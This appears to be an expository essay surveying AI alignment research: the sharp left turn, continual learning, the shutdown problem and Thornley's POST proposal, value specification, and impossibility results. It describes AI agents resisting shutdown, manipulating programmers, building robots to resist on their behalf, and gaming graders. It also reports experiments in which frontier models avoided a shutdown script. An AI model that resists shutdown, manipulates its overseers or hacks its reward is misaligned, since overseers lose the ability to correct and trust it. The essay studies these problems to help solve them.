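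Shlegeris originally listed harmful side effects among the difficulties that shrink. Turner objected that a capable system may know that people would consider something a terrible side effect and still not care. Turner thought safe exploration was different, because an agent that recognizes an experiment as dangerous to its own goals has a reason to look for a safer one. Shlegeris accepted the correction.

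Even safe exploration may not become easy. Another reader pointed out that a system could become able to do something dangerous before it could do it safely. Humans are far better than chimpanzees at thinking about AI safety, but they may still not be good enough at it. Intelligence alone also wouldn't help an agent choose between Wyeth's two identical doors.

Wentworth argued that the core of alignment is the same at every level. In both a superintelligence and Google Maps, Wentworth counts it as an alignment failure when someone asks for one thing and gets another, even though the system could have given them what they wanted. Shah agreed about the core problem but thought the solutions could differ. A problem this broad will appear in any research plan, so researchers choosing what to work on can't use it to identify which subproblem is holding them up.

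It can also be hard to tell whether somebody has chosen an easier goal. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, loosely paraphrased a conversation between two people. One wanted to teach an AI what murder is in today's world and leave the distant future aside. The other suspected that the first also expected AI to transform the world gradually, and replied that over perhaps ten years of such change, people would come to rely on systems whose workings and actions they didn't understand. The AI would then face situations that nobody today could judge, even though the goal had seemed modest.

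### Where the learning happens

Developers train a network by *gradient descent*, adjusting its connection strengths, or *weights*, in many small steps. Byrnes thinks many disagreements about alignment depend on what role this kind of training will play.

On one view, training resembles evolution, in that it produces a system that then does much of its learning by itself, as humans do. The system might think and learn for what feels to it like decades between weight updates, and a sharp left turn could happen in that time. On the other view, which Byrnes favours, training resembles a single human lifetime. Developers write the learning algorithm, and the AI learns as the algorithm runs. In that case, Byrnes expects something like millions of small left turns, as the AI learns that objects still exist when it can't see them or that it is a program running on a computer. Each discovery makes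 the AI more capable, and any of them might disturb its goals.

The hard part differs between these views. If training resembles evolution, the most important learning happens inside a network that nobody designed, and researchers have to find out how it works. If training resembles a lifetime, developers know the learning algorithm and have to choose its rewards, the equivalents of pain and hunger, so that the AI learns to want the right things.

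*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* illustrates the second problem by replacing evolution with a demigod called Ev, who designs and tests humans in Africa 100,000 years ago. Ev chooses every drive deliberately, but still can't foresee what people will invent or how their drives will then make them behave.

The term "inner alignment" also means different things in different research plans. In the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, one learned component predicts how much reward a plan will bring, and inner alignment means that these predictions match the actual rewards. Perfect predictions would be dangerous, because the AI would correctly expect an enormous reward from breaking into its own reward system. So two researchers can both call inner alignment the hard part even if one wants to achieve it fully and the other thinks that would be dangerous.

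Training may also stop being a separate stage. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* calls an agent a *continual learner* if it keeps changing in lasting ways while people are using it. Language models have traditionally kept what they learned in training but not what they learned in conversations. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models able to update their weights from experience may arrive sooner than people commonly assume, which would cause trouble for alignment research that assumes fixed weights.

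In ARC's original approach to ELK, Christiano usually considered one step of gradient descent at a time. He assumed that developers had a reporter that worked before the step, and asked how they could find one that worked after it. If a model also learns by reasoning and keeping notes, its knowledge can change without a gradient step, and the reporter has to work after those changes too. Christiano still put gradient descent first because its problems seemed the most likely to occur, and he knew of no good argument that the other problems would be harder.

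A deployed model might instead keep changing its weights by gradient descent, but learn from its users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant that updates itself whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, its weights differ from those of the model the developers evaluated.

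Developers currently apply safety training last, so little comes afterwards to undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) argues that continual learning would remove this advantage. What a model learns on the job could generalize in ways the developers don't control. An agent could reflect on its values and replace them with a simpler, broader principle. Values could also spread between copies of a model through a shared memory. The post suggests that developers might respond by giving a model a little training in good character each day before returning it to work.

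*What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 talk, warns that many alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, assume a single unchanging model. Researchers who expect models to stay fixed will ask how to get the right values by the end of training, while those who expect continual learning also have to ask how to keep those values as other people, or the model itself, continue to change the model.

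### Disagreements about the goal, the facts and the method

These examples suggest that we can sort disagreements about the hard part by asking what the two researchers would still disagree about if they accepted the same result and the same forecasts.

Researchers with rival plans may disagree because they have different goals. If one wants permanent security from AI takeover and the other wants safe help with the next few years, comparing their plans for achieving the same result may end the dispute. Soares and Shah disagreed about a factual question, whether there would be a sharp left turn. Byrnes also disagreed about the facts with researchers who think training will resemble evolution. Turner and Shah disagreed mainly about method. Both were considering very capable systems trained with rewards, but they disagreed about whether it would be easier to give a system values directly than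 to give it a grader to satisfy.

Strictly speaking, only a disagreement about method can show that difficulty depends on the plan. Researchers with different goals are working on different problems, so they can be expected to find different parts hard. When researchers disagree about the facts, at least one of their forecasts is wrong. Whether a plan has to survive a sharp left turn, for example, depends on whether one happens, regardless of what the researchers assumed.

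The obvious objection is that a research plan always includes a goal and some assumptions, so any difficulty that comes from them comes with the plan. Goals are also often means to something else. People want a pivotal tool because of what it would make possible. Carlsmith cares most about using AI to get through the transition to advanced AI safely, which includes help with designing later systems and making wise decisions about them. If a safe transition is the shared goal, a pivotal tool and a large number of somewhat-better-than-human agents are two methods of pursuing it.

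Some of the facts also depend on what developers choose to do. Soares expects highly capable minds to share roughly one natural structure. Shah replied that if several structures are possible and the dangerous one is only the default, better oversight might make training produce a different one. Developers can also decide whether to release a model that keeps learning.

The objection is right about these cases, which should be counted as disagreements about method. But an assumption is part of the method only if somebody can make it true. A plan that assumes fixed weights avoids the problems of continual learning if the developer keeps the weights fixed. A company deciding what to release can choose to do that, but an outside researcher with no influence over the company can only predict it, and the plan may fail because the prediction is wrong.

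## Whether a difficulty removed by one plan returns in another form

When a researcher changes a plan to avoid a hard subproblem, critics often reply that the difficulty will come back somewhere else. Shah made this reply to Turner, arguing that developers who avoid building a robust grader still have to judge plans accurately during training. If difficulties always come back just as hard, the choice of plan matters much less than it seems. Researchers have worked on two subproblems long enough to check whether this happens. One is how to keep a capable agent from interfering with its own shutdown, and the other is how to tell a machine what people value.

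### Why a utility maximizer interferes with its off switch

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button as a small model of the wider problem of keeping an AI correctable. The agent maximizes expected utility, so it gives every outcome a number and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Its developers give it one utility function for normal operation and another, which favours shutting down, for after somebody presses the button. They must then decide how much a shutdown is worth compared with carrying on.

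Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 to the agent, a shutdown is worth c, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can mislead them, which cuts the chance to 10% but reduces the value of carrying on to 9. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 5 + 0.5c, and misleading the programmers has 8.1 + 0.1c, so the agent misleads them if c is below 7.75. If it can also raise the chance to 90% with the same loss, it does that when c is above 10.25. Between those two values it leaves the button alone. This safe range narrows as the loss from manipulation shrinks. If the loss falls from 1 to 0.1, the range is only 9.775 to 10.025, and if there is no loss, only a value of exactly 10 is safe.

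Soares and colleagues proved in general that an agent with a manipulative option of this kind will take steps to prevent a shutdown when c is too low and to cause one when c is too high. Causing a shutdown could also be harmful, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do something alarming to get the programmers to press it.

Developers could adjust c so that it always equals the value the agent expects from continuing to run. The agent then gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the shutdown button working, because the button matters only once somebody presses it. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to repair broken safety measures, and to build new agents only if those agents would also obey. In 2015 they knew of no proposal that met all their requirements.

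Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an agent the goal of being shut down, which it would achieve by doing useful work. The agent then has no reason to resist shutdown, but this brings back the problem that it may manipulate people into shutting it down. They think this problem is less serious than the original, partly because an agent that escaped human control would shut itself down.

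### Which assumptions produce the problem

An agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer might avoid the problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems from weaker assumptions to find out how different such an agent would have to be. In the table, a *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorems |
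|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts its own next choice and takes this into account now | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care whether it tried to manipulate the button, apart from the results | 1 |
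| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It doesn't care about moving probability between lotteries that it ranks equally | 1 |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y | 1 |
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, it prefers one or ranks them exactly equally | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | It ranks two histories equally if they have the same utility at each step and the same shutdown time | 3 |
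| Patience | It will accept less now for enough more later | 3 |

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, where its choice affects only the probability of a press. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

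The Second Theorem implies that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long period of operation, and prefers more facts to fewer within each. This gives six short histories and six long ones, which form 36 short-long pairs. Suppose the agent ranks the short and long histories with 3 facts equally. It prefers 4 facts to 3 in a long history, so it must also prefer the long history with 4 facts to the short one with 3. Each short history can therefore tie with at most one long history, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

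The Third Theorem shows that patient agents will make sacrifices to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose an agent would forgo discovering 50 facts now to discover 101 later, and doesn't care about extra time in which it discovers nothing. It will then also forgo the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. Patience makes an agent more useful, but it also makes the agent willing to sacrifice more to interfere with the button.

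To be sure an agent won't interfere, developers have to make it violate at least one of these conditions. They might train it to dislike manipulating the button, which would violate the fourth condition in the table. Thornley doubts they could rely on this, because an agent could prevent a shutdown in many ways, such as threatening people, copying itself or building a decoy button. Developers can train it not to do any of these, but they can't tell whether it has learned a general aversion or a list of forbidden methods, or whether the aversion will hold when the stakes are higher.

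Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but prefers to drop it if told to. Similarly, an agent that cares at all about human preferences may want to keep working until somebody asks it to stop. It would then take the request as evidence that carrying on is dangerous, and would care whether it had disobeyed. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks the claim that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning is much stronger.

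This is mainly a factual disagreement about how badly an agent's values are likely to go wrong. Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if the agent cares only about paperclips. Thorstad's dog example is a good reply if the agent has roughly decent values, but developers would first have to give it those values.

### Dropping complete preferences

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up Completeness. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories (possible lives of the agent) of the same length, a condition abbreviated as POST. Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

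An agent that cares about paperclips might always pick the trajectory with more paperclips when both are short or both are long, but choose at random between a short trajectory with 1 paperclip and a long one with either 3 or 300. An agent with complete preferences couldn't do this. Because it prefers 300 paperclips to 3 when both trajectories are long, at most one of those trajectories could tie with the short one.

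Now suppose that people want to shut this agent down, and that resisting would cost it a paperclip:

| Choice | If shut down early | If shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and only 1.2 from allowing it. Thornley's agent compares the two choices separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the shutdown is early, and 3 instead of 2 if it is late, so it allows the shutdown. Thornley calls this property *Neutrality*: the agent never gives up paperclips to make one shutdown time more likely than another.

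An agent that chooses randomly between lengths can still have a preference between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Outside a simple game, each choice gives some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so the agent is choosing between two lotteries over the same lengths, and it can prefer one to the other. Thornley proves that POST leads to Neutrality if the agent also meets several conditions that seem necessary for competence, such as not giving something up to shift the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them. So the agent won't resist when resisting would leave it worse off at some length and better off at none.

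This means the developers don't have to balance the value of a shutdown exactly or define every form of manipulation, but they face several new problems.

One difficulty is recklessness. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can work for $1, with a 1% chance of an early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of one. If it survives, it earns another $100. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But stealing pays a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, and the agent compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, so it steals. Thornley answers that the agent will let people shut it down, so they can retrain it to care about not stealing and try again. Developers would have to get only POST right on the first attempt, and could correct the agent's other preferences over time.

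Another problem looks much more like the original difficulty. Suppose a coin toss will soon determine whether the agent can earn $3 at the end of its work. If the toss goes badly, the agent will keep running but earn nothing more. If the toss goes well, people will probably shut it down before it earns the $3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss goes well. With the robot, the agent earns the $3 in a larger share of the cases in which it runs for the full time. In Thornley's example, this raises its average earnings in those cases from $2.50 to $3.33, so it builds the robot if the robot is cheap enough.

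In that case, an agent trained not to resist shutdown has arranged for something else to resist. Thornley thinks this will rarely matter. The agent no longer has a reason to resist once it knows the result of the toss, so it has to commit itself in advance, which uses resources.

This approach also has a drawback in decision theory. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that two appealing principles conflict when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes. Independence requires that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds. Negative Dominance requires, roughly, that someone who prefers one gamble to another also prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Thornley relies on Negative Dominance and accepts that neutral agents violate Independence.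 Somebody could then lead such an agent through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, which gives it a reason to change its own preferences. Thornley expects this change to be difficult, and expects people to notice if the agent attempts it in the easiest way.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also concludes that incomplete preferences are needed, but starts from the assistance games that Wyeth criticized. As its title indicates, it adds further requirements, including utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. So incomplete preferences may help with more than one plan without being enough for all of them.

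Thorstad thinks the plan gives up too much performance. In a game where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra time is worth. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one 100, the neutral agent averages 50.5 coins and an ordinary agent gets 100. The loss is greater in the example with theft, where the neutral agent gets 3% of what it could have earned. Thornley points out that neutral agents can still make long-term investments, because they act as if they can't affect when they will be shut down. The loss will therefore be small when the agent's actions have little effect on how long it runs, and large when they have a lot.

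### What the training experiments found

Some developers may accept these drawbacks if they can reliably train agents to be neutral. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a training method and tested it on simple agents in gridworlds. The agent plays the same game many times, and its reward shrinks if it repeatedly chooses the same game length. Because it can't remember its earlier choices, it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible at that length.

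Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents: generalizing stochastic choice*, tried this on larger systems. They trained neural networks to collect coins in gridworlds that contained a button for delaying shutdown, then tested them on new gridworlds. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length in a given gridworld, to 1, for an even split between two lengths. Agents with ordinary training scored 0, while agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75. The agents trained with the new reward also collected 74% of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 64 to 67% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly kept these agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

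The study also trained four language models, with between 8 and 20 billion parameters, on 2,048 written tasks. In every task the model chose when it would be shut down, and in most it also chose how good its work would be. On new kinds of task, the models' neutrality scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. They still chose the better work almost every time.

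A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they were shut down, a choice they had not seen in training. In one example, a model summarizing a legal case has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, where it would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, where it would score 9. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75% but lowers both scores by 2. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would never write it, because it lowers the score for both shutdown times.

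| Model | Paid to influence shutdown, ordinary training | Paid to influence shutdown, new training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% |

All four models moved in the right direction, but they still paid to influence shutdown in about two-thirds of cases or more. The training might simply have made their choices more random, but that would only push the rate towards 50%, and Qwen's rate fell from 71% to 45% when the gain from influencing shutdown was small. These figures come from an October 2026 revision. Cullen and colleagues had found that the order of the options partly explained their earlier results, so they reran the experiments with bigger models and randomized the order.

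The theorem guarantees that an agent won't sacrifice anything to influence its shutdown if it fully satisfies POST and the other conditions. These models satisfy them only partly, and nobody has shown how much resistance remains when a capable agent does the same. The models in the experiments also received exact information about how each choice would affect their shutdown. An agent at work would have to notice these effects itself, and might have many ways to influence its shutdown.

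Cullen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem. Training an agent to satisfy POST robustly may be as hard as training it to have good values, and if so, POST would be a poor safeguard against bad values. They expect training for POST to be easier because developers can observe exactly how long a trajectory is but can easily misjudge whether an action was good. This reason is plausible, but they have not yet compared how well the two kinds of training generalize.

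### From writing values down to getting a system to act on them

The other subproblem comes from the plan to write a utility function for an AI. *But exactly how complex and fragile* summarizes the traditional argument that this is hard. Human values are complex, so people can't easily write down what future they want. These values are also fragile, so a slightly wrong description would mostly fit futures that people consider worthless.

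Developers of language models don't write such a description. The models learn from large amounts of human text, and people can ask them in ordinary language whether an outcome would be good. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should change researchers' view of the problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had often said that it would be hard to identify human values in a form that a machine could use. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett thought GPT-4 was already fairly good at identifying human values.

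MIRI researchers replied that they had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to know what people value, and that the difficulty was making it care. Barnett had anticipated part of this reply and stressed that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking that AI wouldn't understand human values. His claim was about whether developers could get a usable account of those values from an AI. A system might understand values perfectly and still give its developers no reliable way to learn its judgments, whereas GPT-4 would usually tell them.

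Both sides can be right about the difficulty, whatever MIRI researchers believed earlier. Suppose describing human values had a difficulty of 10 and getting a system to act on the description had a difficulty of 12. If language models cut the first figure to 2, the hardest part is still the same, as the MIRI researchers said, but the total has fallen from 22 to 14, which is consistent with Barnett's argument. The original plan also required getting the system to act on the description, which is the problem of inner alignment, so this difficulty didn't arise because the description became easier.

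The reduction may be smaller than GPT-4's answers suggest, because different plans need different standards. A model that judges ordinary situations well may still not be a robust grader. Some people in the dispute also meant different things by "human values". GPT-4 can report what people say they value, but MIRI researchers often meant what people would value if they knew more and had thought much longer, and nobody can directly check a model's answers about that. Barnett's evidence is stronger for a plan that needs help with familiar decisions than for one that gives a superintelligence permanent control.

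### Whether a written instruction keeps its meaning

If a model already knows what people mean, developers can try to direct it to the right values with a sentence such as "do what the user intends". Readers of Wyeth's 2026 post disagreed about whether such an instruction would still work after reinforcement learning.

The pointer to the user's intention could fail in two ways. Training might change what the model counts as that intention, or it might make the model act on something else even though it still understands the intention. Reward hacking gives some evidence of both, since some models seem to misunderstand the rules and others plan to fool the grader after being told not to. Better descriptions would help a model that misunderstands the rules, but not one that understands them and disobeys.

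Thorstad reviews an experiment that tested how well models from 2025 followed written instructions about shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering 88 to 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, that rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they wrote that the instruction took priority over any other.

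Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that the way to comply was to keep asking for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained why they wanted the shutdown. Much of the original behaviour therefore probably came from unclear instructions, which is evidence against a strong drive to survive in these models. The result also shows that a written pointer can work very well. But the first wording worked much better on some models than on others, and a developer can't rely on trial and error to find the right wording if a failure would be catastrophic. Nothing harmful depended on the outcome, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model would obey when it had a strong reason not to.

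A written principle may also work better in a prompt than as a lasting part of a model's character, since the effects of OpenAI's training on alignment documents faded in more realistic tests. Developers who rely on written principles therefore have less to specify than someone writing a utility function, but they still have to get the model to follow those principles in situations that look different from training.

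### What it would mean for difficulty to be conserved

A new problem appeared after Thornley changed the plan for shutdown, and an old one remained after language models made values easier to describe. These cases are weak evidence that difficulty is conserved. Until somebody solves alignment, every plan will have an unsolved part that a critic can point to. Researchers also tend to stop talking about difficulties that disappear completely, so the examples people remember will mostly be ones where something came back.

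Nobody can show that difficulty is conserved without a common way to measure it. Physicists can say that energy is conserved because they can measure heat and motion in the same units. Nobody has a unit for comparing the difficulty of making an agent neutral with the difficulty of balancing its utility function.

One possible measure of difficulty is the amount of information developers have to supply. A full description of human values contains as much information as before, but most of it now comes from text people had already written. Developers only have to add enough to pick out the right part of what the model has learned. One participant in the dispute about Barnett's post noted that GPT-4 is roughly a thousand times the size of the human genome. If human values ultimately come from the genome, it isn't surprising that such a large model can represent them. By this measure, the developers'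 task has become much smaller. POST is also an improvement, because stating it takes far less information than a full account of what counts as manipulation. But the measure leaves out the work of getting a system to act on what it has learned.

Another possible measure is how much developers have to get right before they can safely correct their mistakes. Thornley's plan would do well by this measure, because a neutral agent lets people retrain it. Language models' knowledge of human values would do less well, because a system that knows what people want may still resist correction if it isn't motivated to act on that knowledge. The two measures therefore give different estimates of how much progress language models represent. Knowing how many years of research each plan still needs would be more useful to someone choosing between plans, but nobody can estimate this with much confidence.

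Partial progress on one subproblem can also make the other easier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that difficulty is conserved. Thornley's argument requires resisting shutdown to have some downside for the agent, and even a weak, inconsistent aversion to resisting adds to that downside. Partial success in giving an agent good values may therefore make it easier to keep the agent shutdownable. And if developers can shut the agent down, they can tolerate starting with values that are partly wrong.

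For shutdown, the new difficulty is smaller than the old one if developers can make agents neutral more reliably than they can give them good values. Thornley gives good reasons to expect this, but some language models still give something up to influence their shutdown, so developers can't yet do it reliably. Human values have clearly become easier to describe, at least for ordinary decisions. Making a system act on them was difficult from the beginning, and this seemed to be a new form of the old problem only because researchers had used one name for both.

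## Whether any difficulty can be proved for every plan

Soares and Wyeth argued from examples and likely mechanisms, so someone could always answer with a new plan that avoids the difficulty. A mathematical proof could rule that out if it covered every plan. Researchers have proved many results about what algorithms can't do, including a few about alignment. Each result applies to a particular set of methods and a particular definition of success, so its importance for alignment depends on which methods and kinds of success it leaves out.

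### Hard for one algorithm or for all of them

Macready and Wolpert (1995), in *What Makes an Optimization Problem Hard?*, asked whether some problems are harder than others regardless of the algorithm, or whether difficulty exists only relative to an algorithm. They considered problems in which an algorithm searches a finite set of options for the best one. They built two measures of difficulty that don't depend on the choice of algorithm, both based on how hard one problem is for one algorithm. All problems were equally hard under the first measure, which averages difficulty over all possible algorithms, but some classes of problems were harder than others under the second, which uses the best algorithm for each class.

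A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose four boxes contain different amounts of money, and an algorithm opens them one at a time until it has opened the one with the most. We measure the algorithm's work by the number of boxes it opens. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, also count the distinct options an algorithm examines and ignore computing time.

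If box 3 has the most money, an algorithm that starts with box 3 needs one look, and an algorithm that leaves it until last needs four. Over all possible algorithms, box 3 is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth, so the average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4, or 2.5 looks. The average would be the same if the most money were in box 1. (If two boxes tied for the most, it would fall to about 1.7, so this simple count treats problems as equal only when they have the same number of best options.)

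The best algorithm for this one problem opens box 3 first, so it needs only one look. Every other single problem also has an algorithm that opens the right box first, so the best algorithm's number of looks can't show which single problem is harder either. It does differ between classes of problems. If the most money is equally likely to be in any box and the amounts give no clues, the best average is 2.5 looks. If it is always in box 1 or box 2, with equal probability, the best average is 1.5. If it is equally likely to be in any box but the amount in box 1 always reveals where, the best average is 1.75.

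For a single problem, then, the existence of a fast method means little, because finding that method may be as hard as solving the problem. Someone who opens box 3 first either was lucky or already knew the answer. Without further information, a lucky person would also have to open the other three boxes to be sure the search was over.

The same is true of alignment. A developer might train a system in the ordinary way and happen to give it good values. That plan would take very little extra work, but nobody could pick it out in advance, and the developer would still need a way to tell that it had worked. Averaging over all conceivable plans is no more useful, since nearly all of them are hopeless. A useful measure would be the work required by the best plan people can find, including the work of finding it and of getting good reason to trust it. In the invented example, plan 4 took 7 years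 and plan 3 took 18, but if researchers had needed another 12 years to think of plan 4, plan 3 would have been quicker.

A researcher who wants a method that works for many possible AI systems, and for whatever values people turn out to have, is trying to solve a class of problems. Such a class can be hard for every method. But a developer with one system to align might need only a method that works for that system, and a theorem that the class is hard for every method can't rule out that the developer happens to choose one that works.

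### Hard for one kind of proof

A *lower bound* is a proof that every method in a stated class needs at least a certain amount of some resource. One of the best-known examples concerns a simple fact called the *pigeonhole principle*. If five pigeons occupy four holes, at least two of them must share a hole.

A logician can prove this mechanically by writing the opposite claim as 45 short statements and deriving a contradiction from them. Five of the statements each place one pigeon in one of the four holes, and the other forty each rule out one pair of pigeons sharing one particular hole.

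Resolution is a proof method with a single rule, which derives "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P or R". *The intractability of resolution* (Haken, 1985) proves that even the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow faster than any polynomial, and in fact exponentially, as the number of pigeons increases. A cleverer or luckier search therefore can't avoid this growth.

The proof becomes short if the method allows counting. For each pigeon and each hole, we write 1 if the pigeon is in the hole and 0 if it isn't, then add up the numbers. Each of the five pigeons is in some hole, so the total is at least 5. Each of the four holes contains at most one pigeon, so the total is at most 4, which is a contradiction.

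The original statements only forbid pairs of pigeons from sharing a hole, so the limit for three or more has to be derived. Suppose three pigeons might use a hole, and their numbers are x, y and z. The statements about pairs give x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1 and x + z ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2(x + y + z) ≤ 3, so the sum is at most 1.5. Since it has to be a whole number, it is at most 1. The proof method that allows this adding and rounding is called *cutting planes*. Cook, Coullard and Turán showed in *On the complexity of cutting-plane proofs* (1987) that it proves the principle in a polynomial number of steps.

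*Extended resolution* modestly extends resolution by letting a proof introduce abbreviations for combinations of statements. Haken notes that this is enough to give the pigeonhole formulas proofs of polynomial length. But mathematicians have found other formulas for which cutting planes proofs must be exponentially long.

Haken proved his lower bound only for resolution, so it doesn't show that the pigeonhole principle is hard to prove in general. Similarly, even if Turner's argument about graders were made into a theorem, it would not apply to a plan that doesn't need graders.

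### Separating values from mistakes

Many plans require an AI to learn what people value, and one way is to watch what they do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the rewards that would explain people's behaviour. But people make mistakes, so the AI also has to work out where their behaviour fails to serve their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the AI can't do this from behaviour alone.

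Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a *reward function*, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The AI sees only the person's *policy*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. They assume that the AI knows this policy perfectly, so it would learn nothing from further observation.

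The argument starts from the result that any reward function can fit any policy. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. For example, suppose a commuter usually catches the 8.15 train but misses it about once a week. The five explanations below all predict exactly this behaviour.

| Explanation | What the commuter wants | How wants become actions |
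|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To catch the train | Quite well, but the commuter underestimates the walk |
| Indifferent | Nothing | The commuter would act this way whatever the wants |
| Greedy | To take exactly the actions the commuter takes | Perfectly |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly those actions | The commuter always picks the worst action available |
| Negated | To miss the train | The commuter plans as if wanting the opposite |

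The explanations matter because they lead to different kinds of help. An AI that accepts the sensible explanation might remind the commuter to leave earlier, while one that accepts the negated explanation would make sure the commuter missed every train.

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are about as simple as possible. The negated explanation adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so it is about as simple as the sensible one.

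The sensible explanation is probably more complex than the three degenerate ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the indifferent explanation adds 100 bits to the policy and the sensible one adds 5,000. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit, so it would favour the indifferent explanation by a factor of 2⁴⁹⁰⁰.

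Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex. Their evidence is that judgments of rationality vary between cultures and that people have long failed to find a simple theory of human irrationality. They prove their results about the other explanations, but the proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Even if the conjecture is false, the negated explanation is enough to cause serious trouble, because we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

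An AI that knows nothing about the reward function can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. Suppose it has to go left or right, and one direction is worth 1 to the person and the other −1. The worse choice loses 2 compared with the better one. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no other policy guarantees less. More generally, an earlier theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann apply shows that whatever an ignorant agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

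### Which plans escape

This result covers every AI that relies only on behaviour and simplicity, however much data or computing power it has. It doesn't cover an AI that starts with *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for ideas about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions.

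A plan that asks people what they want also needs a normative assumption, because speaking is a kind of behaviour. To the AI, "I want to catch the train" is a sound the commuter makes in certain situations. It becomes evidence of what the commuter wants only if the AI assumes that people usually mean what they say.

Language models make this assumption easier to supply. They learn from text in which people explain one another's actions, so they can predict how people would judge the commuter. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because those judgments are also behaviour. It does show that observation alone can't establish that the judgments are roughly correct, so developers still have to decide that the system should treat them that way. But they don't have to list every human bias, so the theorem is compatible with Barnett's view that values have become easier to specify.

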